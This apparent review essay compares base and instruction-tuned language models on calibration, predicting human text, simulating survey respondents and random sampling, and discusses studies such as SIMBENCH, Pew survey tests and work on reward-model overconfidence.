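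The paper's explanation is that the model implicitly trusts its own output, as though it would have answered differently if it had been unsure. A model forecasting the conversation would also produce high ratings, because in most transcripts people asked to rate an answer they have just given stand by it, whether or not it is right. On either explanation, the rating depends partly on who appears to have given the answer, not only on how likely the answer is to be correct.

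The ratings are also inconsistent. Since exactly one of the four options is correct, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. In the tuned models, the totals averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, when the options were presented as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

### Confidence stated in words

These results seem to contradict an earlier, more hopeful finding. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. It compared two measures of confidence. The first was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common answer, used in place of the model's probability because several of the companies did not reveal token probabilities. The second was the probability the model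 wrote when asked for its best guess and how likely that guess was to be correct. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated, and the expected calibration error (ECE) values for GPT-4 are typical of this pattern.

| Questions | Share of sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

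The gain on SciQ was small when the model gave a single guess. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped much more on both SciQ and TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues liken this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not help.

Stated confidence was not better in every case. Claude 1 was worse calibrated on SciQ when stating its confidence in a single guess (0.265 against 0.216). Llama 2 70B Chat had a lower ECE with stated confidence on all three sets, but on TriviaQA its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the sampled answers did. The sampling also put the Claude models at a disadvantage, because Tian and colleagues used those models' default nucleus sampling at 0.7. This drops less likely answers, so the samples agree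 more than samples from the full distribution would.

The two studies mostly address different questions. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities within the same tuned model, while Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared tuned and base models on the same measure. A tuned model's stated confidence could be better calibrated than its token probabilities and still be worse calibrated than its base model's stated confidence.

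In the 2026 study, the tuned models' average ECE was 0.220 for letter probabilities and 0.608 for stated percentages, whereas Tian and colleagues found stated percentages better calibrated. But the letter probabilities appear to cover only the option the model picked, while the percentages cover all four options. Suppose a model states 90% for every option, and the option it would pick is right 75% of the time. It is 15 points overconfident on its own picks but 65 points overconfident across all four options, because only a quarter of those are correct. This could explain a large part of the difference between 0.220 and 0.608.

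The two studies also tested different models. GPT-4 was a leading model when Tian and colleagues tested it, whereas most of the open models in the later study are small, and the one open model in the earlier study already gave mixed results. The studies don't contradict each other, but the later one shows that good stated confidence depends heavily on the model and on how the question is asked. A fair test would compare both kinds of confidence in the same tuned models, using only answers the models chose themselves.

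### Proposed causes

The formula for penalised reward shows that reward-based tuning pushes a model towards a single answer even if the reward is perfect. Other explanations involve flaws in the reward, such as reward models' preference for responses that sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces this preference to the people who rank the responses, who often favour confident and fluent answers over hedged ones.

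In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea directly on reward models. They took pairs of good and bad responses from a standard benchmark and added a line to each response with a random confidence score from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. When the good response had a low score and the bad one a high score, the models rated the bad response higher much more often than they did without the scores.

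The language models show a matching change. When asked to rate their answers to common-sense questions, models with only SFT gave a range of scores, while versions with further reward-based tuning, through either DPO or PPO, gave scores mostly near the top. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers typically use in RLHF. The comparison starts from SFT models, so it doesn't show how the base models would have rated their answers.

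Leng and colleagues then changed the reward, which gives stronger evidence about the cause than comparing finished models. In one method, they trained the reward model further to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. On GSM8K, this reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary PPO.

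The other method leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, r̄ is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. A response that states 90% confidence gains 0.8 if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. The correction also lowered calibration error, but it isn't a proper score. It is linear in s, so stating 100% is best whenever the expected reward is above average, however small the difference. Training that reached the optimum would therefore produce only extreme confidence scores.

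A reward model's bias toward high confidence scores does not fully explain the miscalibration either. Ordinary PPO made stated confidence worse calibrated even when no training prompt asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could not have rewarded high scores directly. A general bias toward an assured tone might also affect the stated scores, but it is harder to see how it would affect the probabilities of the letters A to D, because letters have no tone.

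*Why Language Models Hallucinate* puts more of the blame on tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming benchmark SWE-bench among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

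In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala proposed subtracting points for errors while leaving "I don't know" at zero. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses c points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when confidence is above 50% for a one-point penalty, or above 75% for a three-point penalty.

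The argument explains why models guess, but it is less successful at explaining why their probabilities are too high. If a test takes only the model's most likely answer, the model scores the same whether it gives that answer a probability of 40% or 100%. Rewarding sampled answers is what pushes the probability towards 100%. Penalties for errors would teach a model when to abstain, but they would not remove this pressure, because whenever the model did answer, it would still get the most reward by always giving its best guess.

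*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that making a model more truthful may reduce its calibration against the training text. Birthdays are a good example because nothing else in a text predicts them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one would expect a base model to give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. A document that begins "She was born on" continues with a date, so a good text model has to spread its probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. A tuned model that answers "I don't know" predicts such documents less well but makes no false claim. This loss of calibration doesn't explain why a tuned model gives nearly 100% probability to a wrong letter in a multiple-choice exam.

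## How well tuned models predict what people write

Predictions of human text are scored against what people wrote, whether or not it is correct. Li and colleagues and several later studies found that tuning raises perplexity on human text. Comparing a model's loss with its entropy can show whether overconfidence contributes to the increase.

### Comparing loss with entropy

Suppose we raise each of a model's next-token probabilities to the power β and rescale them to sum to one. This is the same as setting the temperature to 1/β. With c for the preceding text and w for the token that actually follows, the expected loss is

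L(β) = E[ −β log q(w | c) + log Σ q(v | c)^β ]

Here E is an average over positions in human text, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The unadjusted model has β = 1, where the slope of the curve is

L′(1) = E[ −log q(w | c) ] − E[ −Σ q(v | c) log q(v | c) ]

The first average is the cross-entropy, and the second is the average entropy of the model's predictions. The curve is convex because its second derivative is a variance, which is never negative. Its slope at β = 1 is therefore zero, and the two averages are equal, exactly when no other temperature would lower the loss. If the cross-entropy is higher than the average entropy, a temperature above 1 would lower the loss, so the model is overconfident. If the cross-entropy is lower, the model is underconfident.

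If a beginning continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, a model that gives the two continuations 90% and 10% has a cross-entropy of 0.76 but an entropy of only 0.33. A temperature of 2.6 would restore the true probabilities. A model that gives 70% and 30% passes the check because both quantities are 0.61. A model that gives 50% to each also passes, with both at 0.69, because no temperature changes an even split. The check finds only errors that a single temperature would reduce, and overconfidence in some passages can cancel underconfidence in others.

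The same derivation works for complete texts. We raise the probability of each possible text to the power β and rescale over all texts, and the slope of the loss at β = 1 is again cross-entropy minus entropy. The entropy is now that of the model's distribution over whole texts, so researchers have to estimate it from texts the model generates. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved that the best whole-text exponent makes cross-entropy and entropy equal without raising the loss. They also found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on text it generated, so its output was far too unpredictable.

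The two versions of the check can disagree, because one measures entropy along human text and the other along the model's own samples. The base models that Cao and colleagues tested had too much entropy on their own samples, which suggests that they need sharpening. But token temperatures of 0.95 or lower raised their loss on human text, so their predictions there were not noticeably underconfident.

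Whole-text tempering does something that an ordinary temperature can't. Cao and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, sharpening by a small amount α replaces a token's log-probability with

(1 + α) log q(w | c) − α H(w)

and then rescales, where H(w) is the entropy of everything the model might write after w. The adjustment suppresses tokens that tend to lead into unpredictable text. Exact whole-text tempering is impractical, since it requires a sum over every possible text.

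Cao and colleagues tested how tuning affects this balance by giving base and tuned models the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program and letting them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They measured entropy on the models' own continuations and loss on the human ones. In the Qwen2.5 models, tuning lowered the entropy and raised the loss. In the largest of these, entropy ended up below the loss, so the models went from too random to too certain. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to make the mismatch larger, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the software that splits the text into tokens.

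### Predicting a person's next message

The most detailed recent comparison, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, uses conversations. Kang and colleagues gave each model a conversation up to the point where a person was about to write, and drew eight continuations. They used five sets of dialogues: one from Reddit, two of real users' chats with AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two of conversations between people with a task to complete, such as booking a restaurant (MultiWOZ) or planning a day out (DialOp). The paper lists seven matched pairs and gives detailed results for six.

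For each model, they compared the perplexity of the person's real message with that of a randomly chosen continuation from the model, which serves as an estimate of the model's entropy. This only approximates the whole-text check, which compares totals for complete messages. Perplexity is calculated per token, so the two methods give the same result only if human and generated messages are about equally long. The table shows the perplexities on Reddit.

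| Model | Base, human text | Base, own text | Tuned, human text | Tuned, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 17.9 | 36.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 23.3 | 129.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

Six pairs and five sets of dialogues give 30 comparisons. Tuning raised the perplexity of the human messages in all 30. In 27 of them, the tuned model also assigned a higher probability to its own text than to the person's. The exceptions are Llama on WildChat and Mistral on both sets of chats with assistants.

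Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity, but this understates the gap. In 26 of the 30 comparisons the base model assigned a lower probability to its own text than to the human text, and on WildChat the perplexity of its own text was up to 2.5 times that of the human text. This is the same excess entropy that Cao and colleagues found. Memorisation may widen the gap, since all five sets of dialogues are public and some may have been in the pretraining data, which would make the human messages unusually predictable.

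Tuning harms text prediction much more in some developers' models than in others. Perplexity on human messages rose by 4% to 30% in Mistral Small, while in the two Qwen3 models it became 1.7 to 15 times as high. The Qwen3 figures may exaggerate the harm, because these models usually write out their reasoning before they reply. If the test scored a human message at the point where they would normally start reasoning, part of the increase would reflect the format. But even without Qwen3, the difference between Mistral and Qwen2.5 is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning must make every assistant worse at predicting text by a similar amount.

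### A mixture of speakers

Kang and colleagues explain the difference by treating a base model as a mixture over speakers. Write u for the next message, c for the conversation so far, and z for everything about the speaker that affects the message, such as personality, mood and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

In words, the model first draws a speaker who could plausibly have taken part in this conversation, then a message they might write. A short conversation fits many speakers, so the messages vary widely. A longer sample of one person's writing narrows the range of speakers and makes the predictions more specific.

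Suppose two types of speaker are equally likely, and a polite one ends a conversation with thanks 90% of the time while the other does so 10% of the time. The right forecast for thanks is 50%. If earlier messages make the polite type 80% likely, the forecast rises to 74%. On this account, tuning makes the personality part of z largely independent of the conversation. A model with one fixed, polite personality would forecast 90% in both cases.

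The equation holds for any distribution of messages and any way of classifying their writers, so it can't establish that a network represents speakers internally. But it clarifies what the experiment tests. According to the persona account of Marks and colleagues, a tuned model still predicts text, but mostly the text of one character, the Assistant. If tuning changed nothing else, a tuned model told to write as the user should switch to predicting the user's text. The perplexities suggest that most tuned models do this badly.

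### Whether the messages resemble people's

A model can have low perplexity on human text and still not write like a person. Suppose tuning moves half of a model's probability to replies no person would write, without changing the relative probabilities of the human replies. Every human reply becomes half as likely, which adds 0.69 to its total loss. If the reply is 20 tokens long, its perplexity rises by only 3.5%. Moving 90% of the probability this way would raise it by about 12%, even though no person would write nine in ten of the model's replies.

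MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, can detect this kind of change. It converts each message into a list of numbers representing its content, groups similar messages, and compares how often human and generated messages fall into each group. A score of 1 means the method can't distinguish the two collections. On WildChat, tuning raised Mistral's perplexity on human messages by 13% but lowered its MAUVE score from 0.97 to 0.62.

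The tuned model had the lower MAUVE score in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The exceptions are the two Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ, where tuning raised the score slightly. On Reddit, the base models scored 0.96 to 0.97 and the tuned models 0.41 to 0.90. MAUVE compares only the messages, without the conversations they belong to, so a model that wrote messages indistinguishable from human ones but attached each to the wrong conversation would still get a high score.

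Kang and colleagues therefore also studied the speech acts in the MultiWOZ dialogues, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks. A classifier labelled the acts in each message, and its labels exactly matched the human ones 88.6% of the time. They then compared how often short sequences of these acts occurred in the human dialogues and in versions where a model had written one of the user's turns. For sequences of three turns, four of the six tuned models were further from the human frequencies than their base models were.

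Both Qwen2.5 models were closer to human users' pattern of acts after tuning. For single acts, the distance between the 14B model's frequencies and the users' fell from 0.175 to 0.119 (0 means identical frequencies), but its perplexity on the human messages in the same dialogues rose from 5.1 to 20.1. Perplexity alone would not have shown the closer match in acts, because the model had become much worse at predicting users' words.

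In the trip-planning dialogues, tuned models simulating users expressed more preferences per message than real users did. Each simulated user had a private list of preferences. When the other speaker greeted the user and asked how they were, the real person and the base model just replied that they were well, while the tuned model went on to ask for places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. On average, human messages expressed 0.9 preferences, base models' messages 0.9 to 1.2, and tuned models' messages 2.8 to 6.6. The range for tuned models is probably too high, because they tend to copy the wording of the list, which makes their preferences easier for the automatic annotator to find.

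The tuned models' continuations were also less varied. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct messages a set contains. For eight continuations of a Reddit conversation, it was 6.2 to 6.5 for the base models and 3.3 to 5.1 for the tuned ones. The real difference in repetition is larger, because the researchers removed exact duplicates before calculating the score. But each conversation has only one human reply, so there is no human score for comparison, and a model that wrote random words would score very high. The base models' variety is a strength only because their perplexity and MAUVE scores are also good.

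### A map of a thousand models

A much larger comparison dispenses with prompts and generated text. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, took 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, books and code, and calculated the log-probability of each passage under 1,018 models. Each model then has a list of 10,000 numbers, and models with similar lists make similar predictions. They estimate the divergence between two models p and q from how much the difference between their log-probabilities varies across passages x:

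2 D(p‖q) ≈ Var[ log p(x) − log q(x) ]

The result is in bits per byte, the number of extra bits needed to store each byte of text when a compression program uses the wrong model's probabilities.

Of the other models, DeepSeek's 7B base model is closest to DeepSeek's 16B base model, at a distance of 0.194. The 7B model's own chat version is almost twice as far away, at 0.364. By this measure, tuning changed the 7B model's predictions of ordinary text more than switching to a separately trained network with a different design did. The two base models probably learned from similar data, which would explain why they are so close.

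The distance from the base model depends heavily on the tuning. One version of Llama 3 8B, tuned with a preference method called ORPO, is 0.010 from the base model, while others are at 0.043, 0.101 and 0.330. Llama 2 has a similar spread. When Oyama and colleagues grouped the hundred most downloaded models by similarity, the Llama 2 base model was beside Vicuna 7B, which its developers made from Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations. Meta's chat version was far from the base model, and the smallest group that contains those two also includes Mistral and Qwen models.

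These distances measure how unevenly tuning affects different texts, not which model predicts text better. If tuning lowered the log-probability of every passage by the same amount, the variance would be zero and the map would show no change. The formula also assumes that both models are close to the true distribution. A gap of 0.364 bits per byte makes that assumption questionable, so the ranking of the neighbours is more reliable than the exact figures.

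Oyama and colleagues also made 36 models by blending the weights of the Llama 2 7B base model, its chat version and Vicuna in different proportions. The blends' average log-probability on the passages changed almost in proportion to the mix. At least between these three models, predictive ability declines gradually from base to tuned weights.

### Direct calibration tests and reading times

The most direct test would be to compare reliability diagrams for a base model and its tuned version, based on their next-token predictions on ordinary documents. Such diagrams are scarce. The closest test is a 2023 study of LLaMA 7B by Zhu and colleagues, which found that SFT raised calibration error on ordinary documents and that later RLHF added little. They chose a random position in each document and compared the probability of the model's top token with how often that token was the real one. However,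 they put the instruction "Finish this sentence:" before the text, so this was not quite a test on plain documents.

A test of the top token also leaves out most of the distribution. In *Full-ECE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that covers all of it. At every position, it sorts every token's probability into bins, then checks how often the tokens in each bin came next. They pool the tokens because most are too rare to test separately. In a sample of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared no more than ten times.

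The error on this measure fell steadily as Baichuan 2 7B, a Chinese base model, went through pretraining. Zhu and colleagues, who looked only at the top token, saw the error of a Pythia model level off early, so the whole distribution may take longer to become calibrated than the top token does. Liu and colleagues did not test tuned models, and their measure would miss some of the damage that tuning might do. It uses ten equal bins, so all tokens with a probability below 10% share one bin, where errors can cancel. Anyone with open weights and a collection of recent documents could run the test on a current matched pair of base and tuned models, using finer bins for the unlikely tokens.

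Reading times provide another kind of human evidence, because people tend to read a word more slowly when it is less predictable. Psychologists therefore try to predict reading times from *surprisal*, the negative log-probability a language model gives to each word. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) finds that the surprisal of instruction-tuned models often predicts human reading times worse than that of base models. This suggests that tuning changed the relative surprisals of different words, rather than only making the models overconfident. Researchers usually fit reading times with a regression, which can correct for overconfidence that scales every surprisal by the same factor.

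But reading times are an imperfect test of how well a model predicts text. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) explains that better language models predict reading times better only up to a certain size, beyond which they do worse even though their perplexity keeps improving. In its experiments, which trained models to fit reading times more closely, the models that fitted best tended to have higher perplexity. A large model may draw on more knowledge than any reader has, and so assign high probability to words that readers find surprising. A tuned model's poor fit to reading times therefore shows that it differs from human readers, but not how much worse it predicts what people write.

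### Prompts and baselines

The dialogue experiments gave the two kinds of model different prompts. A base model received a transcript that ended with the label of the person about to write, while a tuned model received the conversation inside a chat message, with instructions to continue as the user and output only the next message. The experiments therefore compare combinations of model and prompt, and a tuned model might do better with another instruction or with the bare transcript. Testing both models with both prompts would separate the effects of model and prompt, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense did with exam questions.

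Different prompts can't explain the results on raw text, where both models read the same words. Those tests have the opposite bias and favor the base model, because plain documents are its natural input and tuned models usually work inside a chat template. Tuned models predict human text worse in both settings, so an unsuitable prompt is unlikely to be the main reason. It could still explain much of the gap in some models, especially Qwen3.

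The other objection is that many recent base models, which serve as the baseline, were already trained on instruction data during pretraining. Given an empty prompt, the most likely text from the Llama 3 8B base model is a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer, which is not typical of web pages. The developers of OLMo 1.7 disclosed that they added a collection of instruction tasks late in pretraining. Cao and colleagues suspect that a late stage of cleaner, less varied data also explains why entropy errors shrink faster with size in newer model families than in older ones, but most of the developers have not published enough detail to check this.

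This contamination could bias the comparison either way. If pretraining has already moved the base model towards an assistant's style, the difference between the base and tuned models understates how far the tuned model is from human writing. But a base model that has seen many chats with assistants has an advantage in predicting what users will write next in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, so its good scores there are weaker evidence that it models people in general. Reddit is a better test in this respect, and the differences there are large.

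On Reddit, the tuned Qwen2.5 14B has a loss of 3.47 per token on people's comments and 1.02 on its own, so it is far too certain of its own replies. This conclusion doesn't depend on what the base model had read, because it comes only from comparing the tuned model's entropy with its loss on human text.

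## Describing a distribution and producing one

A tuned model that assigns far too much probability to its own replies may still represent how much people's replies vary. Researchers can test this with opinion surveys, where the correct answer is a set of percentages. A model can supply these in two ways. In *emulation*, it answers the question many times, as if it were a different respondent each time, and the researcher counts the answers. In *estimation*, it states the percentages directly. If tuning erased the model's information about the distribution, both methods should become less accurate, but if tuning only changed how the model chooses its words, estimation should remain accurate.

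### One survey, two kinds of question

Grief-Albert and colleagues ran both tests on three matched pairs. They used 59 four-option survey questions on economic issues from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They compared the models with all respondents and with six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For emulation, they drew 100 free-text answers to each question without showing the model the options, and another language model matched each answer to an option. A base model continued an interview transcript, in which the participant might already have said "I am a Democrat." They instructed a tuned model to answer as such a person and sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.5. For estimation, they showed both kinds of model the options and had them give a percentage for each.

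The error measure is *total variation distance* (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% disagree, while a model's answers split 90 to 10, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3, so 30% of the model's answers would have to change to match the survey. The table shows the average TVD over the seven conditions.

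| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better than their tuned versions at emulation (answering as the public would) in every pair and every condition. The tuned models were better at estimation (stating what the public thinks) in the two larger pairs, and the 7B pair nearly tied.

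The base models' emulation is less impressive than the comparison suggests. Giving each option 25% would score 0.271, so by this measure they barely beat an even split, and part of their lead over the tuned models may come from spreading their answers widely. Two other results show that they do more than spread their answers. On a measure that also counts how many steps along the answer scale each error is, they beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. They also reproduced which groups differ most from each other. Their distances between groups correlated with the human ones at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models.

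Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. Sharpening alone could double them. If 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, sharpening with an exponent of 2.5 changes these figures to 73% and 27%, widening the gap from 20 points to 47.

The matching step may make the base models look slightly better than they are. The matching model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200 answers, and random mistakes make answers look more evenly spread and groups more alike. It also couldn't use 13% to 21% of the base models' answers, depending on the base model.

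### Earlier evidence and stated targets

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had already found in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that tuned models describe distributions better than they sample from them. In their simplest test, the prompt gave the odds of a biased coin and asked for a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from the stated odds. The models' answers were much closer when the prompt asked for 30 flips in a row or for the odds themselves.

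They then tested five tuned models on surveys about politics, global values and interest in books. GPT-4's average TVD was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers in a row, and 0.550 when the researchers read its next-token probabilities for the options. An even split would have scored 0.363. Even 30 draws from the true distribution would score 0.115 on average, so much of the gap between the first two figures may come from the small sample. Sampling error can't explain the 0.550, because the researchers read those probabilities directly. Rescaling the probabilities with a suitable temperature reduced GPT-4's error to 0.273, but reduced Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469. GPT-4's probabilities therefore look like a reasonable distribution that is too sharp, while Llama's contain errors that no single temperature can fix.

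Meister and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show that tuning causes the gap. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions. They told each model to sample from stated distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and compared 200 answers with each target. Tuning raised the average TVD from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

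Further training alone does not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens without instructions scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model. Jang and colleagues also added the weight changes from tuning to a base model in increasing proportions, using the same prompt throughout. The error rose with the proportion, and rose further when they added 125%. This is strong evidence that instruction tuning itself harms sampling, even when it consists only of SFT.

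These tasks give weaker evidence that the knowledge survives, because the prompt states the target and a model can describe it by copying. Their survey experiment is more informative. On 100 Pew questions, GPT-4o had a TVD of 0.22 when it stated the distribution and 0.46 when it answered as 100 people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In a smaller test that repeated each pairing of person and question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the pairings. Real people who share these six traits would disagree more often, because the traits seldom determine an opinion.

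Even good estimates of survey results don't prove that a model still models the distribution of text. Pew publishes its findings, so a model could have learned as a fact that most Americans hold some view, without being able to write as those Americans would. People can estimate opinions too. The crowd workers whom Meister and colleagues recruited were somewhat less accurate than GPT-4 on the same surveys, with an average total variation distance (TVD) of 0.250 against 0.204. The estimation results therefore count against the idea that tuning erases knowledge of what people think, but are weaker evidence on whether it preserves a model of how they write.

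### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts found a similar loss in tasks other than surveys. They asked Llama 3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a mild preference for 7, while Meta's tuned versions answered 7 most of the time. The bias remained after West and Potts adjusted the temperature to account for differences in entropy, so tuning had done more than sharpen the original distribution.

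When they asked for ten numbers in a row, the totals became much more even, partly because the tuned models avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often include three repeats, as the base models' sequences did, but the tuned models' sequences most often had none. A model can balance its answers when the earlier ones are in its context, which may also explain why the models in the coin test did better with 30 flips than with one.

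The base model's advantage in hide-and-seek also holds in rock-paper-scissors, where perfectly random play would break even. Against the same kind of opponent, the 70B base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, compared with 21 for the SFT version and 50 for Meta's tuned version. The tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

West and Potts then had people compare short poems by the base model and two tuned ones. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant, and it won on overall preference for only one topic. Judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The comparison was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests why training on human preferences might reduce variety.

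Newer models still have trouble with random draws. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. With 1,000 separate requests per distribution, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. When asked for all 1,000 numbers in a single request, the median model passed 7% of the tests. With a sample this large, the test can detect even modest deviations, so a failure doesn't mean the numbers were useless.

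Some models can get around the problem by working through a calculation before they answer. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that the strongest models generate fairly good random numbers if they write out the steps of a random-number algorithm. In *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026), GPT-5 Mini wrote a random string and used it to calculate whether to act. In one setting where the target was 0.01%, it acted 0.0033% of the time. These models can use a stated probability correctly in a calculation, even though their next-token probabilities don't match it.

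### A benchmark on which tuned models win

A much larger comparison seems to contradict the Pew results. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other judgements, and tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's responses. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split))

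A perfect match scores 100, and an even split scores 0. (For stability, Hu and colleagues average the denominator over each dataset.) The best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9.

The benchmark tests the two kinds of model differently, which accounts for most of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues read a base model's distribution from its next-token probabilities for the options, but asked tuned models to state percentages. The benchmark therefore compares something close to emulation by base models with estimation by tuned ones. When they read the tuned models' token probabilities instead, every tuned model they checked scored much worse, many of them far below zero.

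The same mixed comparison on the Pew questions gives a similar result. The tuned Olmo 3 32B's stated percentages (0.185) beat its base model's sampled answers (0.274), and Qwen3 14B shows the same advantage, but at 7B the base model is ahead (0.248 against 0.285). Size also matters in the benchmark, where tuning raised Qwen2.5 72B from 13.3 to 27.6 and Llama 3.1 70B from 1.2 to 16.6, but lowered OLMo 2 7B from 2.6 to −21.4. The 25-point gap between the best tuned and best base models exaggerates the benefit of tuning, because Claude's base model was not available for comparison.

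The benefit of tuning also depends on how divided people are. Hu and colleagues measured this division with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. Across 13 matched pairs, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly agree. The gain disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and above that tuning lowered the score. The correlation between entropy and gain is −0.94, but it is based on averages over groups of questions, which hide most of the variation between individual questions.

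Part of this trend would appear even if base models had learned nothing about which issues divide people. A model that always spreads its probability evenly has no error when opinion splits evenly and a large error when everyone agrees. A base model with fairly flat probabilities would therefore look best on divisive questions.

Disagreement among respondents probably doesn't explain the difference from the Pew results. For respondents as a whole, the answers to the Pew questions are on average 0.251 from an even split. A question with answers of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% is about that far from even and has a normalised entropy of 0.87. If such questions are typical, the benchmark's trend predicts that tuned models' stated percentages would be slightly worse than base models' sampled answers, but in the two larger pairs they were clearly better.

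Hu and colleagues also estimate that tuning adds 6.5 points directly, perhaps by improving instruction following, and subtracts 1.7 points by lowering the entropy of predictions. But the estimate can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned models in their data were also questioned differently from the base models. The 6.5 points therefore include whatever a model gains from being allowed to state percentages.

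### An assistant in character or a loss of entropy

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of emulation. The first, based on the persona account of Marks and colleagues, is that a tuned model asked to answer as a Republican would produce the Assistant's impression of a Republican, while a base model could draw on Republican voices directly. The Assistant would still estimate public opinion well, since reporting what it knows about the subject is part of its job. The second explanation is simpler and involves no character: tuning lowers the entropy of the output.

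Some evidence links the narrowing to the assistant format. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the chat template. Removing the template made the responses more varied in 41 of 45 comparisons. Even plain-text labels for the user and the assistant reduced variety compared with the bare instruction. In a similar test of 14 models, *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that metaphors about time were mostly rivers and weavers with the template, but also included mirrors, currency and shadows without it.

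If tuning reduced entropy equally in every context, the loss would remain when the template was removed. But tuning could teach a model to give narrow answers after certain markers without giving it a character, so these results don't settle whether it has one. They also measure only variety. Without the template, a model might go off task, which would increase variety without making its answers more like people's.

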